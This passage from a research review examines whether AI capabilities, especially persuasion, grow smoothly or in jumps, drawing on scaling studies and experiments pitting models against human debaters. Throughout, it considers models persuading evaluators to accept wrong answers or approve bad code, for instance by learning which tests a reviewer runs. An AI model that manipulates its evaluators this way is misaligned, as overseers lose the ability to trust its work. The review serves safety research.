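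Muşat's experiments suggest that having enough layers is only part of what a model needs. Muşat trained 64 transformers, with one to eight layers, on each of two versions of the task. In one version, the networks had to output every link in a five-step chain, and the later links took more layers to learn. In the other, they had to output only the end of a three-step chain, and all 64 failed, including those with eight layers. When training rewarded the intermediate links, the networks always learned them in order. A 24-layer network made slow progress for 450 passes through its data, then suddenly acquired the first mechanism it needed. It acquired the next one quickly, because that mechanism reused the first, but the last took much longer.

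Zhao and colleagues also found a minimum size. Single-layer networks, however wide, never managed counting sequences longer than those they had trained on, though they were nearly perfect on the trained lengths. On addition, the cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly once networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well before success became the usual result. A researcher who trained only one network of each size would therefore probably overestimate the minimum, concluding that networks of some sizes could not do a task that a few lucky runs could.

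### Wrong options

Even if p rises smoothly, that may not be enough to predict a score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why for multiple-choice tests. The three researchers who wrote the 2023 paper on metrics also worked on this study, and its findings make their earlier conclusion look less hopeful.

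A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts 0.5 on one of the wrong options, it gets the question wrong, even though the probability of the correct answer is still 0.4.

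The score can also go up and down with scale while the probability of the correct option keeps rising. Before the scorer restricts the model to the listed options, the model spreads its probability over every token it could produce, so the correct option and a wrong one can both gain. Suppose three models of increasing size give the correct option probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, and give its closest rival 0.01, 0.15 and 0.20. The first and third models answer correctly, but the second picks the rival.

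Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely the models' scores correlated with training compute. On one science benchmark, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. The share fell to about 40% when the score counted only the probability on the listed options, and it fell further when answers were scored as right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

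The Brier score had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, but it didn't restore the lost predictability here, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Averaging over a whole test doesn't fix this either. Accuracy depends on whether any wrong option is more probable than the right one on a particular question, which is hard to infer from the average probability of wrong options. The researchers found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as models grow, so it may be possible to forecast both. But for the same probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

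The same thing can happen when an evaluator picks the better of two answers. A persuasive wrong answer wins only if the evaluator prefers it to the alternative, so even if its appeal grows steadily, a researcher can't predict the verdict without also knowing how good the alternative is.

### Loss as the measure of scale

Some jumps might look less mysterious if they were plotted against something other than model size. Size is a rough guide to how well a model has learned, since a small model with enough good data can outperform a larger one. LLaMA-13B, for example, had less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters and used less training computation, but could beat it on MMLU.

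Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against loss on the training text. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese, and tested copies saved during training on 12 sets of questions. Copies with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in each language), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and less training, stayed near chance on all four.

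This change of axis makes the three models' curves line up, but the flat stretch remains. On the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and neither improved on guessing until the loss fell to about the same level. They point out that the Brier score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. If the score adds up the squared errors on all four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while one that always puts 0.25 on each option scores 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 counts as progress. Du and colleagues suspect that this explains LaMDA's smooth curves. By their reckoning, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the rescored tasks. They had to infer how the 2023 paper had scaled its Brier scores, so their objection is plausible but unproven.

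The loss threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to other models or compared with OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Berti and colleagues cite a case, reported by Elhady and colleagues (2025), in which two models had the same perplexity but differed greatly in emergent abilities after a change in the training data.

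Small models may also look worse than they would with better tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters while varying settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no regular relation between size and loss. The relation became clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. About 8% of combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A careless choice of settings therefore hurts small models more and could make them look incapable next to larger ones, so some reported jumps may partly be due to differences in tuning.

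### Forecasting a jump by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to predict some jumps from models that haven't made them yet. When they fine-tuned models on a task (trained them further on examples of it), the ability appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would. With more examples, it appeared in still weaker models.

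They describe each curve as a flat line at the level of guessing, followed by a slope. The bend falls at a loss E, which depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The researchers estimate k, α and C from experiments with different amounts of data, then extend the curve down to the few examples that would normally appear in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should gain the ability without fine-tuning.

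The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models. They fitted the curve to saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter version, nearly all of which performed at the level of guessing without fine-tuning, and checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) of the true value. They then removed the strongest copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, they could predict the bend using models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to pass it, compared with 3.9 times less for school mathematics, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

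In a harder test they used LLaMA 2, whose largest version, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of a set of difficult programming problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this against. The example also shows that a tolerance of 0.1 nats can be generous. The gap between 70 and 325 billion parameters was only about 0.15 nats, so an error of 0.1 at that point on the curve would mean misjudging the size by a factor of two or three.

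These results suggest that a flat score can hide the fact that a small model is close to gaining an ability. Threshold emergence may therefore be partly predictable from fine-tuned models, even when nobody could predict the jump from the scores alone. But Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the point where scores start to rise, and they warn that it may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, which could easily include persuading a careful evaluator.

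### Is persuasion one skill or many?

The experiments don't justify assuming either gradual or sudden growth in abilities that nobody has tested. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Whether influence over evaluators scales reliably depends on what it consists of.

Persuasive ability could be a broad mix of ordinary skills, as the case for smooth growth assumes. Even if each skill appeared suddenly, the skills would probably appear at different model sizes, so overall persuasive ability would rise gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a study by Gadre and colleagues (2024) in which results averaged over dozens of varied benchmarks followed clearer trends than results on single tasks.

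Alternatively, influence over a particular evaluator could depend on a component that a model either has or lacks, like the attention patterns in the Pythia models. If that component were the ability to work out what the evaluator checks, a model without it would fail no matter how well it wrote.

Zhao and colleagues' method could help distinguish whether persuasion is a broad skill or depends on a component that some models lack. A researcher could train the same small persuader from many random seeds and measure how far each copy shifts an evaluator's confidence in wrong answers. If persuasion is a broad skill, the results should cluster around a single value that rises as the models grow. Two separate clusters would suggest a component that some of the small models already have and others lack.

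## Experiments on people with models of different sizes

Two large experiments have measured how far language models of different sizes can move people's political opinions. The participants weren't checking a model's work, so the results are only indirect evidence about evaluators. The researchers told every model to persuade, so they measured how well the models could persuade people, not whether they would try to without being told. But both experiments covered a wide range of model sizes and gave most of the models the same post-training, which makes it possible to separate the effect of scale from other changes.

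### One message from each of 24 models

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write short political arguments, which they showed to people in the United States. Twenty-two were open models from five families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained all 22 on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. The other two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were leading commercial models at the time. Their developers hadn't published their sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

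Each model wrote three arguments of about 200 words on each of ten issues, such as abolishing the electoral college, for a total of 720 messages. Each of the 25,982 participants read one message from a model or a person, or no message, and then rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points (pp). The effect grew by 1.26 pp (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87) for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, which is 2.9 pp for every tenfold increase in parameters, or 0.9 pp for every doubling.

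A straight line on a logarithmic axis means that multiplying model size by the same factor always adds the same gain. Going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion adds 2.9 pp, and so does going from 70 billion to 700 billion. But the second step takes 630 billion extra parameters rather than 63 billion, so each one adds a tenth as much on average. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, shows the results on both kinds of axis. On an ordinary axis, the curve climbs steeply among the small models and then seems to level off, while on a logarithmic axis it is a straight line. A reader who saw only the ordinary axis could mistake the steep part for threshold emergence and the flatter part for a ceiling, although a logarithmic curve has neither.

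### Is there a ceiling?

The researchers also tried curves that do level off. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which has the same form as the formula from psychological testing, with the logarithm of model size in place of ability. Leaving aside its starting level, it is

effect = c / (1 + (m/N)^k)

where N is the number of parameters, c is the ceiling, m is the size at which the effect reaches half the ceiling, and k sets how sharply it rises. Take some invented values: a ceiling of 12 pp, m of 5 billion and k of 1. Models with 0.5, 5, 50 and 500 billion parameters would then have effects of 1.1, 6.0, 10.9 and 11.9 pp. The first two tenfold steps would each add 4.9 pp, and the last would add only 1.0.

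Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the actual ceiling for single messages is about 12 percentage points (pp). They extended their best-fitting curve and estimated that, compared with a model with 300 billion parameters, one with 3 trillion would be less than 1 pp more persuasive and one with 30 trillion would be 1.25 pp more persuasive. Extending the straight line instead gives gains of 2.9 and 5.8 pp, so the estimates depend heavily on the choice of curve.

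Persuasiveness clearly rises with model size, but the data provide only modest evidence for choosing the S-shaped curve, in which the rise levels off, over the logarithmic one, in which it continues. The AIC, a standard measure of fit, favours the S-shaped curve by 9 points, but the BIC, which penalises complicated curves more heavily, favours it by only 1.5. When the researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 points with the S-shaped curve and 1.47 with the logarithmic one.

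The preprint's title claimed a "log scaling law", while the published title mentions only diminishing returns. The more cautious title is justified, because the published paper added the comparison of curves, in which the logarithmic one came third.

The gain from size also varied between issues, with a standard deviation of 0.87 pp per logarithmic unit around the average of 1.26. In the preprint, size made little difference on affirmative action but a large difference on veterans' healthcare. The overall effect was also small on affirmative action and large on veterans' healthcare, so the gains from size may differ less as a proportion of the overall effect than in percentage points.

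### Writing coherently and staying on topic

To find out why larger models did better, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one point for being legible, one for being about the right issue, and one for arguing for the right side. Models that averaged 2 points or less had no estimated persuasive effect. The effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3 points. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. The messages' length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and use of moral or emotional language didn't significantly predict it either.

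This looks like the kind of threshold that appears when failing any part of a task ruins the result, though it is sharper than that alone would produce. A model that met each of the three criteria two-thirds of the time, independently of the others, would average 2 points, and about 30% of its messages would meet all three. Those messages should have persuaded some people. Messages that argued for the wrong side may have cancelled out their effect, or the estimate may be imprecise at the low end.

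GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores, so if coherent writing were the whole reason that larger models persuade better, making them even larger would not make them more persuasive. The published paper calls the score only a potential explanation. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and the score rises with model size, so it could reflect some other skill that also grows with size.

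### Conversations with larger and smaller models

The second experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), tested 19 models on 707 British political issues and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. Most participants had a conversation with a model instead of reading one message, and rated their agreement before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 pp, and having a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 pp more.

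Across the seventeen models in the analysis of scale, each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 pp (1.07 to 2.13). Ten were open models that the researchers had trained on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, so that only scale and model family differed. Among these, the gain was 1.83 pp (1.42 to 2.25). The other seven had their developers' own post-training, and their gain was 0.32 pp (−1.18 to 1.85), which could easily be zero.

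The table lists the ten models with identical post-training. The last column is the straight line that the researchers fitted to them.

| Model | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | Measured effect (pp) | Fitted line (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 26 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 58 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 168 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 336 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
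| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 768 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1,296 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6,300 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36,450 | 8.7 | 8.8 |

Most of the measured effects have a margin of error of a little over 1 percentage point, and no model's effect is far above those of smaller models. The effect grows fastest between the 1.8-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, where it more than triples while compute grows about sixfold. Even there, the 4-billion-parameter model's effect falls between the other two.

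The smaller models' results also predict those of the larger ones fairly well. A line fitted to the first five rows predicts 10.7 pp for the largest Llama model, which had more than 100 times the compute of any model used in the fit. The measured effect was 8.7 pp, so the prediction was 2 pp too high, which is within its margin of error of about 2.4 pp. A line fitted to just the first three rows predicts 8.1 pp, which is closer, but this is luck, because its margin of error is about 6 pp.

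Training compute may not be the best predictor of persuasiveness. The smaller Llama model and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model used almost the same compute, because Meta trained its model on nearly four times as much text. Yet the Qwen model was 2.1 pp more persuasive, a bigger difference than a tenfold increase in compute would usually make. In the single-message study, too, the number of parameters predicted persuasiveness much better than the amount of training text did. Two models are too few to tell whether parameters also matter more than training text in conversation, or whether Qwen models are more persuasive than Llama models of similar compute for other reasons.

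The different axes also make the studies harder to compare. If a developer increases parameters tenfold and keeps the amount of training text the same, compute rises tenfold, and the conversation study implies a gain of 1.8 pp. If the developer also uses ten times as much text, compute rises a hundredfold and the implied gain is 3.7 pp. The single-message gain of 2.9 pp falls between the two, so it isn't clear that size matters more in one setting than the other.

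The conversation results suggest that coherent writing is not the whole explanation. In the single-message study, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was about as persuasive as the leading commercial models, which suggests that it wrote well enough for the task. In conversation, the effect still rose from 5.4 percentage points at that size to 8.7 for the largest Llama model. Larger models must have been better at something else, and the researchers' main candidate is the number of checkable claims the models made.

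### Larger gains without larger models

OpenAI released one version of GPT-4o in August 2024 and another in March 2025, and outsiders believe the two are the same size. Averaged over all the conditions in which both were tested, the later version was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive (2.9 to 4.1). On the line fitted to all 17 models, a gain that large would take about 160 times the compute. The March version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which probably used about 5 and 12 times as much compute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run the experiments, attributes the difference to post-training in its summary, *How do AI models persuade?*. OpenAI didn't publish its changes, so outsiders can't tell which of them made the model more persuasive or whether the company intended that effect.

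With open models, the researchers could control the post-training. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the person saw the one that the researchers' reward model rated most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 5.9 to 9.0 percentage points and that of the 405-billion-parameter one from 7.6 to 9.8. The gap between the two shrank from 1.7 to 0.8 points, although the larger model had about 50 times the compute of the smaller one.

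Although the researchers class this method as post-training, selecting replies doesn't change the persuader's parameters. The small model could already write the more persuasive replies, but it didn't reliably produce them first. A test that used only its first replies would have underestimated how persuasive someone could make it by selecting among several. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest the same.

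Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 pp, which wasn't significant. Imitation had worked much better with the written arguments in Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment. The experiments differed in too many ways to say why, but they show that the same kind of training can have very different effects on persuasion. Selection helped less with models that had already been through a developer's own post-training, adding 0.63 pp on average. The researchers suspect that these models write such similar candidates that choosing among them makes little difference.

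Prompts, the written instructions given to a model, also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers compared seven strategies with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 pp. Two strategies from the literature on human persuasion, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction.

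The best prompt, which was the information prompt, didn't help every model equally. In one experiment, GPT-4.5 had an effect of 14.7 pp with the information prompt and 11.0 pp with the others. For the August version of GPT-4o, the figures were 9.9 and 8.2 pp. The gap between the models was 4.8 pp with the information prompt and 2.8 pp without it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) found that information-based prompts made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but made GPT substantially less persuasive. If a researcher uses a single prompt for every model, the choice of prompt could therefore affect how fast persuasiveness appears to grow from one model to the next.

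Giving the model information about its listener made much less difference. The researchers tried putting the person's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, training on conversations that included personal details, and letting the reward model use those details. On average, personalisation added 0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64). In smaller studies, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*) found no significant difference between tailored and untailored GPT-4 messages, and Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*) found no clear advantage from tailoring. These results may not carry over to evaluators, because the personal details were things like age, politics and stated opinions. A model trying to get bad code approved would gain much more from knowing which tests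 the reviewer runs.

Finally, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the combinations of model, prompt, training and personalisation predicted to be most persuasive. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp across all conditions. The 15.9 pp effect is well above the 12 pp ceiling from the single-message study, which applied to models that had not been trained to persuade and were limited to 200 words.

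### How strong is the case for smooth growth?

Models with the same post-training gradually became more persuasive across a 5,000-fold range of compute. The measure was average agreement, which is a continuous metric, so the usual metric artefact can't explain these results.

Averaging over thousands of people could still hide sudden changes of mind in individual listeners, just as it could among reviewers with different standards.

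Each point in the table also comes from a single trained model. If persuasion depends on the random seed as much as performance on Zhao and colleagues' tasks did, some of the irregularities in the table could be due to chance, including the high score of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The ten open models debated only ten issues in the main test of scale. The researchers used the rest of the 707 issues to study prompting and post-training.

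The evidence is weakest for the largest models, which matter most. Only seven models had their developers' own post-training. The interval for their gain per tenfold increase in compute includes zero, but its upper end just reaches the 1.83 percentage points found among the open models. A direct comparison did find a significantly smaller gain among the developers' models, by 1.39 percentage points (0.11 to 2.72). But post-training differed between these models, so the smaller gain doesn't show that scale stops mattering for the largest models.

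The positions of these models on the horizontal axis are partly guesswork too. For the GPT and Grok models, the researchers relied mostly on outside estimates of compute. Their figure for GPT-4.5 comes from industry insiders who suggested it used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. With so few models, a tenfold error in one estimate could noticeably change the slope.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled published studies and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, but it had only three to five studies of each. The *Levers* experiments ended in May 2025, and later models have had far more post-training. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested some of these later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but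 their aim was to compare AI with people, not to measure the effect of scale.

There may still be a threshold among the smallest models. The smallest Qwen model's effect was 1.2 pp, with an interval that just includes zero, and the three smallest models all fall below the fitted line. A flexible curve predicted the ten open models slightly better than the straight line did, though not significantly. Together with the coherence scores from the single-message study, these results suggest that persuasiveness starts near zero, rises fastest once models can hold a sensible conversation, and then rises more slowly.

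Every model that a developer would now consider releasing is far past that threshold, so it mostly no longer matters for political persuasion. A model may need more skill to have any effect on other audiences. Almost any adult can follow a 200-word argument about foreign aid, and a model needs only clear English and a few relevant points to have some effect. A mathematician checking a proof would reject a wrong one with an obvious gap, however clearly the model had written it. The threshold there would be the ability to make an error that the mathematician doesn't notice, and a model might reach it only after years of steady gains in ordinary persuasion.

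## Experiments against human persuaders, and evidence from outside the laboratory

Early experiments found that language models and people were about equally persuasive. By 2026, models were beating champion debaters. Contests with people are a poor measure of how rapidly or suddenly models became more persuasive, because the results also depend on who the opponents are and how the two sides communicate.

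### From parity to a lead

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants and models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average difference in persuasiveness between models and people was 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance (p = 0.53). The individual results varied far more than chance would explain. A combination of model, format and topic accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but there were only 12 results to explain and the factors overlapped. All three studies of GPT-3 used a single written message, while both studies of Claude used conversation, so any advantage for Claude could come from the newer model or from the chance to reply.

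One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025, revised version), put people in a position rather like an evaluator's. They earned money for correct answers to a quiz of ten two-option questions, while a chat partner argued for an assigned answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding, and the quiz takers knew that the advice might be unhelpful. When the assigned answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human persuader. When it was right, the figures were 88.6% and 85.1%. A model from 2024 could therefore already talk people into wrong answers more often than a paid person could, although its influence declined over the course of the quiz and the human persuaders' didn't.

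Chen, Kalla and Le compared newer models with campaign advertisements in August 2025, using 12,988 participants. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in which an advocate argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others discussed the question by text with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. The video raised the share of participants supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average.

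A technical fault left the video on their other issue, the minimum wage, blank, so the researchers used an estimate from their own earlier experiment, in which a similar advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points. When they reweighted that experiment's participants to resemble the new ones, the estimate fell to 5.9 points. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, which is 3.9 points above the original estimate and 7.7 points above the reweighted one.

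The earlier experiment found no significant difference between a chatbot and an advertisement, and Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their comparison is rather uneven. The chatbots typically wrote 614 words over seven turns, while an advocate speaking at an ordinary pace says about 150 words a minute.

### Debaters and canvassers

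Hackenburg and colleagues gave human persuaders a much better chance. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a person or a model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All were prompted to provide facts, the instruction that had worked best in the *Levers* experiments.

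| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect against control (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | About 13 conversations in a qualifying tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
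| AI | – | Information prompt | 13.9 |

The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 entrants to the tournament. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues by vote and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

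The AI figure averages the first two experiments. Including the canvassers' experiment lowers it by about one percentage point and leaves AI 4.6 pp ahead of the uncoached debaters, with an interval from 3.1 to 6.1. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none matched the average model. The highest estimate was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater.

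In the final experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. This shows that the models' advantage extends beyond answers on a form, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than setting up a monthly payment. All the contests took place in writing, and the researchers caution that human persuaders may do better by voice or face to face.

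Most of the change in opinion didn't last. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was not distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. In earlier experiments, which followed people for a shorter time, more of the effect remained. David Rand, a senior author of two of them, said that about half remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

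The fading of persuasive effects over time matters for elections but does little to protect evaluators. A reviewer who approves a program usually does so within minutes of reading it, when the model's influence is strongest.

### Overtaking people

Suppose that five successive models would score 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 pp in the same test. Their scores rise steadily, but against expert debaters who score 8.3 pp, the first three models lose and the last two win. "More persuasive than an expert" is a thresholded metric, with the expert's score as the threshold, so it can make steady growth look sudden. It can also miss real jumps, since a model that went from 10 to 20 pp would beat the experts both before and after.

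The narrow range of human ability makes the change of rank look even more abrupt. Only 5 pp separate random laypeople from coached champions, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation among individual persuaders within a group is about 0.7 pp. If so, a model with an effect of 7.6 pp would beat about 16% of the elite debaters, and one with an effect of 9.0 pp would beat about 84%. The difference between these two models is 1.4 pp, slightly less than the gain from a tenfold increase in compute in the *Levers* experiments.

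Nobody knows when AI systems overtook expert human persuaders, because no comparable group of experts faced GPT-3 or GPT-4 under the same rules. AI systems first matched human persuaders and later beat them, which fits either steady growth or a sudden jump in ability.

Plotting the measured effects by date instead of using the rankings could mislead, because the studies differ in much more than their models. Hackenburg and colleagues measured average agreement, while Chen and colleagues' headline results count how many more people took the chatbot's side. If 20 in every 100 people sit just below the middle of the scale, a two-point shift could carry all of them across it, so a small change in average agreement would add 20 percentage points to the count.

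Audiences also differ in how easily they are persuaded. Vanguard reports that chatbots moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election, and moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points in Canada and Poland in 2025. American voters may simply have been harder to persuade, even though a graph of these results by date would suggest that chatbots' persuasiveness more than doubled within a year.

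Chen and colleagues' two experiments show that results are hard to combine even within one research group. In November 2025 they tested Grok 4 again, along with three newer models, on 6,157 people. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the share of people who sided with the chatbot on the minimum wage.

| Developer | August 2025 model | Effect | November 2025 model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
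| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1 | Gemini 3 | 13.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 11.7 | GPT-5 | 14.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 12.7 | Grok 4 | 10.7 |

In the table, Anthropic's models barely improved between August and November, and Google's got slightly worse. But Grok 4 lost 2.0 points even though the same model was tested both times. Some of that drop may be chance, and some may come from a change in the design. In August, the chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage with everyone, including people who already opposed it, while in November they argued against whatever the participant believed.

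Using Grok 4 as a common baseline gives a different result. Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 to 6.0 points and Gemini's from 1.4 to 2.9, while GPT went from 1.0 points behind to 3.8 ahead. All three newer models therefore seem to have improved, but each change has a margin of error of up to about 5 points. A reliable growth curve would require testing many more models in the same experiment, or retesting several old models in every new one. The experiments that varied model size come much closer to this than any of the contests with people.

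### Why the models win

*Levers* checked 466,769 claims made by its models and concluded that prompting and persuasion training worked largely by getting models to supply more information, but also made that information less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a related explanation for the models' lead over humans, which is that a model can put more fact-checkable claims into a conversation than a person can type. The number of such claims is the conversation's claim density.

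The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In one condition, the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, which cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its effect fell by 4.2 pp, matching that of the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 pp, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

Listeners' ratings changed as the explanation predicts. Their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they learned from it each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect.

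The accuracy of claims mattered little. Counting only the accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, at 75%. A persuader's share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up. This is worrying for human evaluation, at least where the evaluator doesn't check claims independently.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to fewer than 5. The slowed-down AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have won comfortably, because on a logarithmic scale the step from 5 claims to 12 is most of the distance from 12 to 37, which corresponded to a 4.2 pp difference. Each of the debaters' claims was probably more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues'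 analysis weakly supports this, with humans 1.4 pp more persuasive than AI for a given number of claims (−0.1 to 3.0). The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Chen and colleagues' results are a more serious challenge. They found no overall benefit from the information prompt used in the *Levers* experiments. The prompt reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17.4 to 20.3. Of the four models tested in November, GPT-5 had the largest effect with a plain instruction to persuade and the smallest with the information prompt, though the margins of error are wide.

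They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations on the use of ten strategies. Heavy use of sources and numbers was not significantly associated with changes of opinion. Calls to action, such as urging the listener to phone a state representative, had the strongest positive association. The causation could be reversed, because a chatbot may propose action only when its listener is already starting to change their mind.

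The two sets of results are compatible if facts help only up to a point. A chatbot that writes more than 700 words already makes many claims, and on a logarithmic scale a few more add little. If the prompt also discourages other things the model does well, the model could become less persuasive overall. In Rand's experiments, chatbots became far less persuasive when told not to use facts, but Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation generally.

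Liu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models persuade better than people because they express more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this and found that their models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and that adjusting for such language didn't reduce the models' lead.

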